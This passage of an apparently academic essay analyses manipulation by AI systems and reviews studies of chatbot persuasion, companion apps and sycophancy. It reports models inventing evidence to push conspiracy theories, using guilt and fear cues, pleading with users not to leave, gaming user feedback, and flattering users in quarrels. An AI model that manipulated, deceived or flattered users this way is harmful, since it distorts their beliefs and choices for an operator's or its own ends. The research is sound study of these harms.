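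But suppose another user, otherwise just like her, clicks on crime posts 60 per cent of the time from the start. Judged by his original opinions, three crime posts are worth 1.8 clicks and three gardening posts 1.5, so the system shows him crime posts, and he ends up frightened too. It has no incentive to change his opinions, but it changes them as a side effect of giving him what he already liked. The same would happen to anyone if every available post were frightening. Engineers would also need to know what users thought before the system influenced them, which is hard to learn from clicks made afterwards.

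Penalizing a system for changing users' opinions, much as Harms proposed penalizing changes to what people want, would reward the system for keeping people from developing new interests.

An incentive doesn't guarantee influence either. With too little data or training, a system might never learn how crime posts affect later clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that influence can also arise without this kind of incentive. A language model trained only to predict text can learn manipulative lines from novels, even though nothing a reader does affects its score.

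### Four axes and a test for intent

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine the axes into a definition, because they find problems with including each one.

Intent distinguishes systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that merely have one. On this account, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense does not imply that the system has a mind or moral status, or that its designers are any less responsible for the behaviour. Without a condition like this, a definition of manipulation would include accidents. For example, engineers often have a system try random actions during training to find out which are rewarded. If one of these actions happened to influence someone covertly and harmfully,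 it would be odd to call it manipulation, even if the training rewarded the result.

There is no agreed way to measure intent. One proposal, by Henry Ashton, draws on criminal law. In its most basic form, a system intends a result of its action if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that the action will cause the result.
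4. The result benefits it.

The system that showed crime posts could have shown gardening posts instead. It can observe clicks, which count towards its score, but it cannot observe fear. On Ashton's definition, it could therefore intend the clicks without intending the fear that produces them, even though the fear makes its influence look manipulative.

Another test is based on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If a system adapts so as to keep or increase its influence on a person, Carroll and colleagues suggest, its behaviour seems to result from planning. Suppose users grow tired of crime, so that crime posts no longer raise later clicks but posts about illness do. A system would seem to be planning to raise later clicks if it switched to posts about illness, but not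 if it kept showing crime posts.

This test reverses the counterfactual-control criterion, because we change the target's responses and observe what the influencer does. It is closer to Yaffe's condition about the captor who would correct any sign of rebellion in the child. But a trained system may switch from posts about crime to posts about illness only when engineers retrain it on new data. The system would then adapt during training, and it might not plan at all when it chooses a post for a particular user.

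Looking inside the system may not settle whether it intends to manipulate someone. It might not represent a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, in which case a plan to influence that person might not be recognizable as one. Laws also differ on whether manipulation requires intent. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

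Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. This seems too strict, because it would count a parent who gives in to a child's open nagging as coerced. It is also unclear whether people must be unaware of how the system makes its choices, how engineers trained it, or even that it is operating. Asking people whether they were aware is an unreliable test, since they may be mistaken and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

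To measure whether a system harms its users, we need something to compare them with. If we compared them with how they were before, we would count every significant change as harmful, including learning the news. It seems better to compare them with how they would have changed without the system, but the alternative could be posts in date order, a competitor's system or no website. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that standard, a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn would be manipulative, even though it has to influence them to be useful.

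### Whether language models have goals

A language model's aim, if it has one, is harder to identify because its training has no single target as simple as clicks. Carroll and colleagues think that training on human feedback probably creates an incentive to win raters' approval by any available means, and some models have since learned to game users' feedback. This leaves open whether the trained model has goals of its own.

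Philosophers distinguish an intention, which is a plan or purpose, from intentionality, which is the property of being about something. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses intentionality to explain how a perception of a dog can be mistaken when no dog is present. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several leading theories of representation. They separately consider a model's dispositions to act, which matter more for manipulation because a model could represent a user's fears accurately and have no tendency to exploit them.

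*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. It considers Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words can be about the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and things outside it. Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. For example, it could produce a sentence about dogs without meaning to say anything.

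Hattiangadi and Schoubye take a stronger position in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen had suggested that a very modest intention might be enough, the intention to be part of a community that speaks the language. They saw no clear argument either way on whether models can have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that speakers often need more specific intentions to settle what an ambiguous word means. For example, someone who arranges to meet a friend at the bank must have either the riverbank or the building in mind.

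This dispute matters less for manipulation than for meaning. A user will read a flattering reply in the usual way whatever produced it, and may act on it. To apply the criteria, it would help to know whether we can predict what a model will do by attributing aims to it. For example, we can predict a chess program's moves fairly well by supposing that it wants to win. Some philosophers think that successful prediction is also enough for having aims. On their view, a system has an intention if attributing one makes good sense of its overall behaviour, even if the system isn't conscious.

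In *What are large language models doing?*, Keith Frankish (2024) asks whether a model's replies are intentional actions, as similar replies from a person would be. He observes that treating models as having beliefs and desires gives us considerable power to predict them. Yet he finds it implausible both that they have desires to communicate and that they don't.

Prediction is difficult when we don't know which goals to attribute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts models with animals, whose main drives, such as feeding and fleeing, are easy to guess. A model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. A model that endorses a user's mistake might represent the truth and aim to please, or it might aim to be accurate and share the mistake. Catching the model in a contradiction doesn't help much,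 because it is unclear which statement gives its real belief.

Models that act as well as talk may provide better evidence, since a coding agent's actions can contradict its words. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines agents' internal representations as well as their behaviour. There is also less uncertainty when someone has written an aim into the model's instructions, such as persuading people to support a particular policy. Researchers can then reverse the instruction and see whether people end up believing the opposite. This tests for counterfactual control but doesn't settle whether the model intends anything.

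## Persuasion by AI systems

In most experiments on AI persuasion, the model's aim is known because the researchers write it into the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before a conversation and that users normally don't see. Whoever writes these instructions is the operator. In an experiment the operator is the researcher, but elsewhere it could be a political campaign, a shop or the company behind an app.

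Such experiments can measure counterfactual control directly. Researchers can assign a model's goal at random, so that it argues for a claim with some participants and against it with others. The two groups are alike on average in everything except the model's goal, so any difference in what they later believe or do shows how much their beliefs or actions depend on that goal. With Irving and Tonya, we had to imagine what would have happened if he had wanted something else. Many studies instead compare a persuasive conversation with a neutral one, which measures power in Dahl's sense.

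### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far, covering 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. On a scale of 0 to 100, their opinions moved an average of 9.4 points further than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

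The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different training after pretraining | 3.5 |
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
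| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

This reward model predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion, not how much they would like it. Personal information helped surprisingly little, given that much of the worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each voter. The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

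These claims were often less accurate. Across the whole study, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o, 62 per cent were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, and 78 per cent when they didn't. In the most persuasive combination of settings, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

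Newer models also persuade better than skilled people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several models with 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

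It is hard to say whether piling up claims is rational persuasion. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants mostly could not tell which were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If the claims are true, the first two explanations are compatible with people weighing reasons. The third makes the model look more like Cohen's man at the photocopier, who jumped the queue by offering something that only had the form of a reason.

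All three criteria concern what a target does as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking to a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. However, the experiments found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. An operator's control over people's opinions is therefore a poor guide to its control over their actions.

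### Arguing for and against the same theory

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a language model could durably reduce a person's belief in a conspiracy theory. Follow-up experiments found that the effect came mainly from facts and evidence, and that the conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

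This left open whether a model could do the same when there was little evidence to give. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants described a conspiracy theory they held about the event and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A conversation with a model that argued against the theory lowered this rating by about 7 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic. It also lowered the rating more than a list of the known facts did.

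Very little was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended reliable sources. These methods still seem to give people reasons, since having little evidence is a good reason not to be confident. Two months later, people from the Trump experiment were less inclined to see a hidden truth behind a second attempt on his life. But people from the Kirk experiment were no less suspicious than others about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although they scored slightly lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

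A model that can weaken false beliefs might also be able to strengthen them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The last column of the table adds the two changes in belief to give the model's counterfactual control, in points of belief.

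| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 25 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 41 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 39 |

A participant whom GPT-4o talks into a false theory and one whom it talks out of it are thus under exactly the same control. This follows from the measure itself. Suppose A is believing the theory and B is not believing it. Then the chance of B is always 1 minus the chance of A, and

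$$P(B \mid \text{aims at } B) - P(B \mid \text{aims at } A) = P(A \mid \text{aims at } A) - P(A \mid \text{aims at } B)$$

When there are only two options, control is the same whichever one the influencer wants, so no experiment could use control to distinguish correcting someone from misleading them.

Dahl's measure could distinguish them, because it compares the effect of each conversation with no influence at all. The experiments had no such comparison group, but earlier studies had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated, so the changes in belief are a reasonable substitute. GPT-4o without safeguards changed beliefs by 13.6 points when misleading people and 12.1 when correcting them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Corrections were more likely to produce very large changes, moving 16 per cent of participants by at least 40 points, compared with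 7 per cent for misleading arguments.

If more power over what people do meant more manipulation, the results for public statements would make correcting people more manipulative than arguing for their theory. Participants in the last experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after the model argued against it. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, which could have been chance.

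The experiments also test the repair that excused the honest doctor, which kept her honesty fixed while changing her aim. Costello and colleagues did something similar by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, whichever side it was assigned. The model corrected people nearly as well as before, but its ability to mislead them fell by almost two-thirds. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but ended up arguing against it.

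So control that remains under a commitment to accuracy seems to be a better sign of rational persuasion than control alone. It is imperfect, because the accurate model still raised belief by 4.6 points. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, like a car dealer who says nothing false but doesn't mention a known fault. To exclude this, the repair would need a standard for fair presentation, which the idea of control doesn't provide.

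### Manipulative cues

Another way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion is to look at how a model tries to influence people. The researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who wrote *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* looked for eight cues in the replies of Gemini 3 Pro:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- turning people against another group
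- creating doubt about other people, institutions or the news
- creating doubt about the user's own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The study had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them turned over cards with one-sided information, and the rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal. In one version, Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative cues, and in the other it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information.

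A second AI system checked the policy conversations for cues. It found them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the first system was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when the first system was given only the goal. These rates are approximate. The second system's labels matched those of experts on 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched those of ordinary raters on only 57 per cent of difficult ones.

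Using more cues did not reliably increase the effect. The next table shows the share of participants who changed sides, among those who initially opposed the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| Topic | Cards | Gemini, given only the goal | Gemini, also told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Health was the only topic in which the difference between the two versions of Gemini was larger than chance would explain. The researchers made the same comparison for four outcomes in each of the three topics, including whether people would sign a petition or give up part of their pay. Asking for cues made a clear difference in three of the twelve comparisons. Results also varied by country, and India differed most from the other two.

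Some cues may even have been counterproductive. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked another group or cast doubt on people and institutions. But the researchers did not assign individual cues at random, and a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

If an appeal to guilt only makes a person more stubborn, it gives the operator no control, so under the counterfactual-control criterion it isn't manipulation. Most people would call it a failed attempt at manipulation and would still object to it. The means criterion describes such attempts better because it depends on the plan. DeepMind's researchers similarly treat the use of cues as a harm separate from any effect.

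A list of cues can also pick out influences that seem benign. In the conversations about Trump and Kirk, the model sometimes told people that "unfounded theories" were disrespectful to the victims and their families. This could easily count as an appeal to guilt, and a theory's being disrespectful is not evidence that it is false. A model can therefore use a bad reason while steering someone toward the truth, as Irving did when he lied to keep Tonya away from an abusive partner.

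*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 more recent models advise a simulated user, rather than human participants, in 1,000 situations, often with a hidden objective. An AI judge scored each conversation on 15 manipulative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower than all four despite being about as capable, so manipulative behaviour doesn't simply increase with ability. Higher scores were associated with less resistance from the simulated user. But GPT-4o played the user, so this is weak evidence about people, and it fits poorly with DeepMind's results from human participants.

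### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments have agreed to spend several minutes on one topic. Ordinary users mostly ask about other things, which makes it harder for an operator to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for three months. For the last eight weeks, some voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do this only in passing, when there was a natural opening in the conversation.

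The secret instructions moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with an unmodified chatbot. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Another group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a model openly argued against their view. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the two effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

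The hidden version had few chances to persuade anyone. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40 per cent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Hidden instructions worked better when people were already discussing the relevant subject. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media, and a chatbot secretly told to praise it moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations.

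The secret instructions seem more manipulative than the open argument, because people relied on the chatbot for other things and didn't know it was working against their opinions. But the secret instructions gave the operator much less control, just as the subliminal messages gave less control over Carl than his friend's suggestions did. Carl's extra snacks added up over six months, whereas Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in their weekly surveys that the effect was growing.

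### Where the source of the act lies

Under Deery and Nahmias's test, an operator meets the external-cause criterion only if the operator's instruction predicts the user's act better than the user's own decision does.

Real operators fall well short of this. If the conversations about petitions put nobody off signing, they changed what about one participant in five did. A participant's own decision to sign would have predicted the signature almost perfectly, so the source of the signature lies in the person who signed. The same is true when the evidence is invented. Someone whom a model has convinced of a false theory still decides whether to post about it, just as Othello decided to kill Desdemona. The criterion therefore clears honest and dishonest operators alike.

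Treating sources as a matter of degree doesn't help much. The operator's share would then depend on how strongly the instruction affects people, and its effect on their beliefs is about equally strong whether the model corrects or misleads them.

The test is more useful for comparing the outside causes with one another. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in 97 per cent of conversations, so the operator's choice largely determined which side it took. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21 per cent. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and the participants it was told to convince ended up 14 points less convinced. OpenAI's training best explains what GPT-5.2 told them, since the model usually took the same side whatever the operator wanted.

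### Whose end the user serves

The means criterion fits instructed persuasion best, because the operator has an end and a plan. A fundraiser wants donations and a campaign wants votes, and each uses the model as an instrument, whether or not the model has aims of its own. An operator who wants people to have accurate beliefs also has an end in this thin sense. So, as with the honest salesperson, whether the operator is manipulating the user depends on whether the plan is to make the user reason badly.

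An operator who tells a model to invent evidence clearly has such a plan. One participant in the conspiracy experiments was 49 per cent confident that the government used aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 per cent. It fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the false claims. The participant was responding to evidence throughout, which is how Renzo thinks manipulation works, and the plan would have failed with someone who ignored evidence.

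An operator who tells a model to use only accurate, relevant and fairly presented facts has no such plan, even if the model persuades people just as much.

Many real operators would probably fall between these cases, asking for persuasion and leaving the method to the model. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models made more false claims when told to concentrate on good evidence. Gemini used manipulative cues in nearly one reply in eleven when its instructions didn't ask for any. On Renzo's account, an operator who gets such results without intending them hasn't manipulated anyone. On Baron's account, an operator who wants to change people's minds and doesn't care how the model does it would count as manipulative. Baron's account seems right for a campaign that knows about these results and doesn't check what its chatbot tells voters.

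Companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, make the operator's plan harder to identify. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37 per cent of replies to the goodbye used what the researchers classed as emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that the companion would suffer. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

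The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, they stayed 16 seconds on average. When it said that it existed only for them and begged them not to go, they stayed 42 seconds. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept them for 98 seconds.

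The promise of one more thing made people curious, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to write back. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Many who kept writing did so politely, and in three-quarters of the conversations examined, the person said again that they wanted to leave. An angry answer still counts as use of the app, so the companion's replies can serve a company's interest in engagement even if no user believes the companion needs them.

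Companies that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have a reason to want longer conversations. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that some of them build these tactics in deliberately, but an outside audit can't show whether they do. A model might also pick up pleading from fictional romances, or from training that favoured replies that kept people talking. If a company asked for the pleading, the means criterion applies to the company as it does to Jack, who used Jill's fear of losing her job to get his way about the holidays. If nobody asked for it, the user may stay just as long, but it is much less clear whether anyone had a plan for the user's reasoning.

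## Sycophancy and its effects on users

In the persuasion experiments, someone other than the user chose what the model would argue for, whereas a sycophantic model shifts its answers towards what the user already believes, wants or has done. Two people who bring opposite sides of the same quarrel to a chatbot can therefore both leave more certain that they were right.

The word "sycophant" comes from ancient Athens. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and to rules about exporting figs. It came to mean someone who made false accusations for personal advantage. In modern dictionaries, sycophancy means insincere praise of powerful people out of self-interest. Most AI researchers define it without reference to motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70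 papers on the subject, treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's answers because researchers can rarely observe intent.

### Facts, opinions and self-image

The most studied form of sycophancy is giving way on facts. In a typical test, a researcher asks a model a question with a known answer, then asks "Are you sure?" or insists on something false. The more often the model abandons a correct answer, the more sycophantic it is.

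A model can also mirror a user's opinions. To test for this, a researcher might include the user's political views in the prompt and check whether the model's policy recommendations change to match. This is harder to score because there is no correct answer. Atwell and colleagues, whose work the review describes, suggest measuring how much further a model moves towards the user's view than a perfectly rational reasoner would after seeing the same evidence. But people can disagree about what a rational reasoner would conclude.

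The third kind is validating a person's conduct or self-image. Cheng, Lee and colleagues call this social sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies, "You did what's right for you." The reply reassures the user about what they did, but a test of agreement would miss it because it contradicts what the user said.

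Any of these can happen openly or through omission, framing and tone. For example, a model might mention only the evidence for a user's opinion without ever endorsing it. The table gives the number of reviewed papers that cover each form, with some papers counted more than once.

| What the answer favours | Openly | By omission, framing or tone |
|---|---|---|
| The user's factual claims | 44 | 11 |
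| The user's opinions and values | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities and character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

A definition also has to separate sycophancy from ordinary kindness. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The user expresses a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves.
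2. The model's answer moves towards it.
3. The move costs accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction the user should have had.

The test for the third condition is whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. Suppose a student writes that she failed an exam and feels she was treated unfairly. A model that sympathises with her disappointment meets only the first two conditions. If it tells her, without evidence, that the marking must have been unfair, it meets all three. The test is easy to apply to a factual question such as the capital of France, but harder to apply to a family quarrel, where two honest advisers might well disagree.

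### Why benchmarks rank models in opposite orders

SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, which tests how models respond to people seeking personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues argue that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours rather than a single trait, which would allow both rankings to be correct. Developers can train a model not to give in on facts without changing how readily it tells people that they behaved well.

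Other studies in the review support this explanation. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent agreement and praise separately, and that researchers can increase or decrease one without changing the other. The two can also affect people differently. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

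Experts don't agree on where sycophancy begins. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, of whom 94 per cent considered it a significant problem in current systems. The researchers then rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of the average ratings was 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, while deferential language scored only 0.21. When an answer favoured the user's opinions or claims, the experts rated it about equally sycophantic whether it did so openly or subtly.

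Batzner and colleagues object instead that sycophancy is supposed to be a way of winning people's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the behaviour. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may simply be unreliable. They recommend a more neutral name, such as "agreeableness bias", for results obtained without human judgements. Their criticism of the word is fair, and later studies have begun to ask people how they perceive the behaviour. But an answer can mislead someone who doesn't find it flattering, so perception can't be the only thing worth measuring.

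The disagreement about kinds of sycophancy makes developers' claims about their own models hard to interpret. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after acknowledging that it was sycophantic, and reported changes to reduce sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 that August. But on the ELEPHANT benchmark, GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic when people asked for personal advice. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses, since a model can also be too discouraging.

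Developers' documents for the autumn 2026 models don't show how sycophantic those models are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users, and simulated conversations about mental health. No heading in its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment mentions sycophancy, although some of the tests may be relevant to it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on a set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing, a category too broad to show whether a model flatters people less.

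Most benchmarks also use one question or a very short exchange. In Anthropic's data on real conversations, which Ye and colleagues cite, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those where the user did not.

### Advice about quarrels

The most detailed evidence about effects on users concerns social sycophancy. In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues gave three sets of queries to 11 models, including GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open models from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. Another AI system judged whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

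| Queries | Number | Affirmed by people | Affirmed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts, such as lying or faking a signature | 6,560 | no human figure | 47% |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since the models' rate for general advice was 48 points above the human rate of 39 per cent.

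These rates leave out answers that neither endorsed nor criticised the user's action. The typical model's rate for general requests for advice covers only 885 of its 3,027 answers. Models usually avoided taking a clear side on these questions, but they nearly always sided with the user when they did take one.

Three preregistered experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which other users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The sycophantic version of the model affirmed people about as often as leading commercial models do.

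Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were with sycophantic replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
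| Imagined dispute, with replies said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In relative terms, people in the live conversations felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In their messages to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received affirmation.

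Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the sycophantic model 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more likely to want to use it again. A warm style made no clear difference to their judgements of the dispute. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI, but the sycophantic replies changed their judgements of the dispute just as much.

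One possible reason is that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People often ask for advice to learn what they have overlooked, and Cheng and colleagues warn that uncritical affirmation may leave them worse off than no advice when it seems neutral. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Many participants described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest" even when the models had merely repeated their views.

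The experiments had no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as agreement. They therefore compare the effects of affirming people with those of criticising them. Some of the difference may arise because criticism made people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. In the live conversations, nobody independently established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. But the researchers assigned the models at random, so both groups should have had equally good cases on average, and the difference in confidence came from the models.

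All the participants lived in the United States, and the experiments measured intentions after a single interaction. Those intentions may not predict behaviour, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments the conversations that changed attitudes most did not clearly change behaviour most.

### How an ideal reasoner can be misled

A more extreme worry is that repeated agreement over a long conversation could lead someone into delusion. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, believed he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs.

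It would be natural to blame such cases on poor reasoning. Chandra and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulated user who makes no errors of reasoning. She is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her confidence by exactly the amount that the rules of probability require. In their example, she is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

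1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 60 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 per cent chance that she voices that view.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts, such as the results of a study and a report of a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. When it is impartial, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim most supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true.
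4. The user updates her confidence and begins the next round.

The chance that the chatbot is sycophantic in any given round is π, which runs from 0 to 1. At first, the user assumes that π is 0. She updates by Bayes' rule, which in this case is

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}$$

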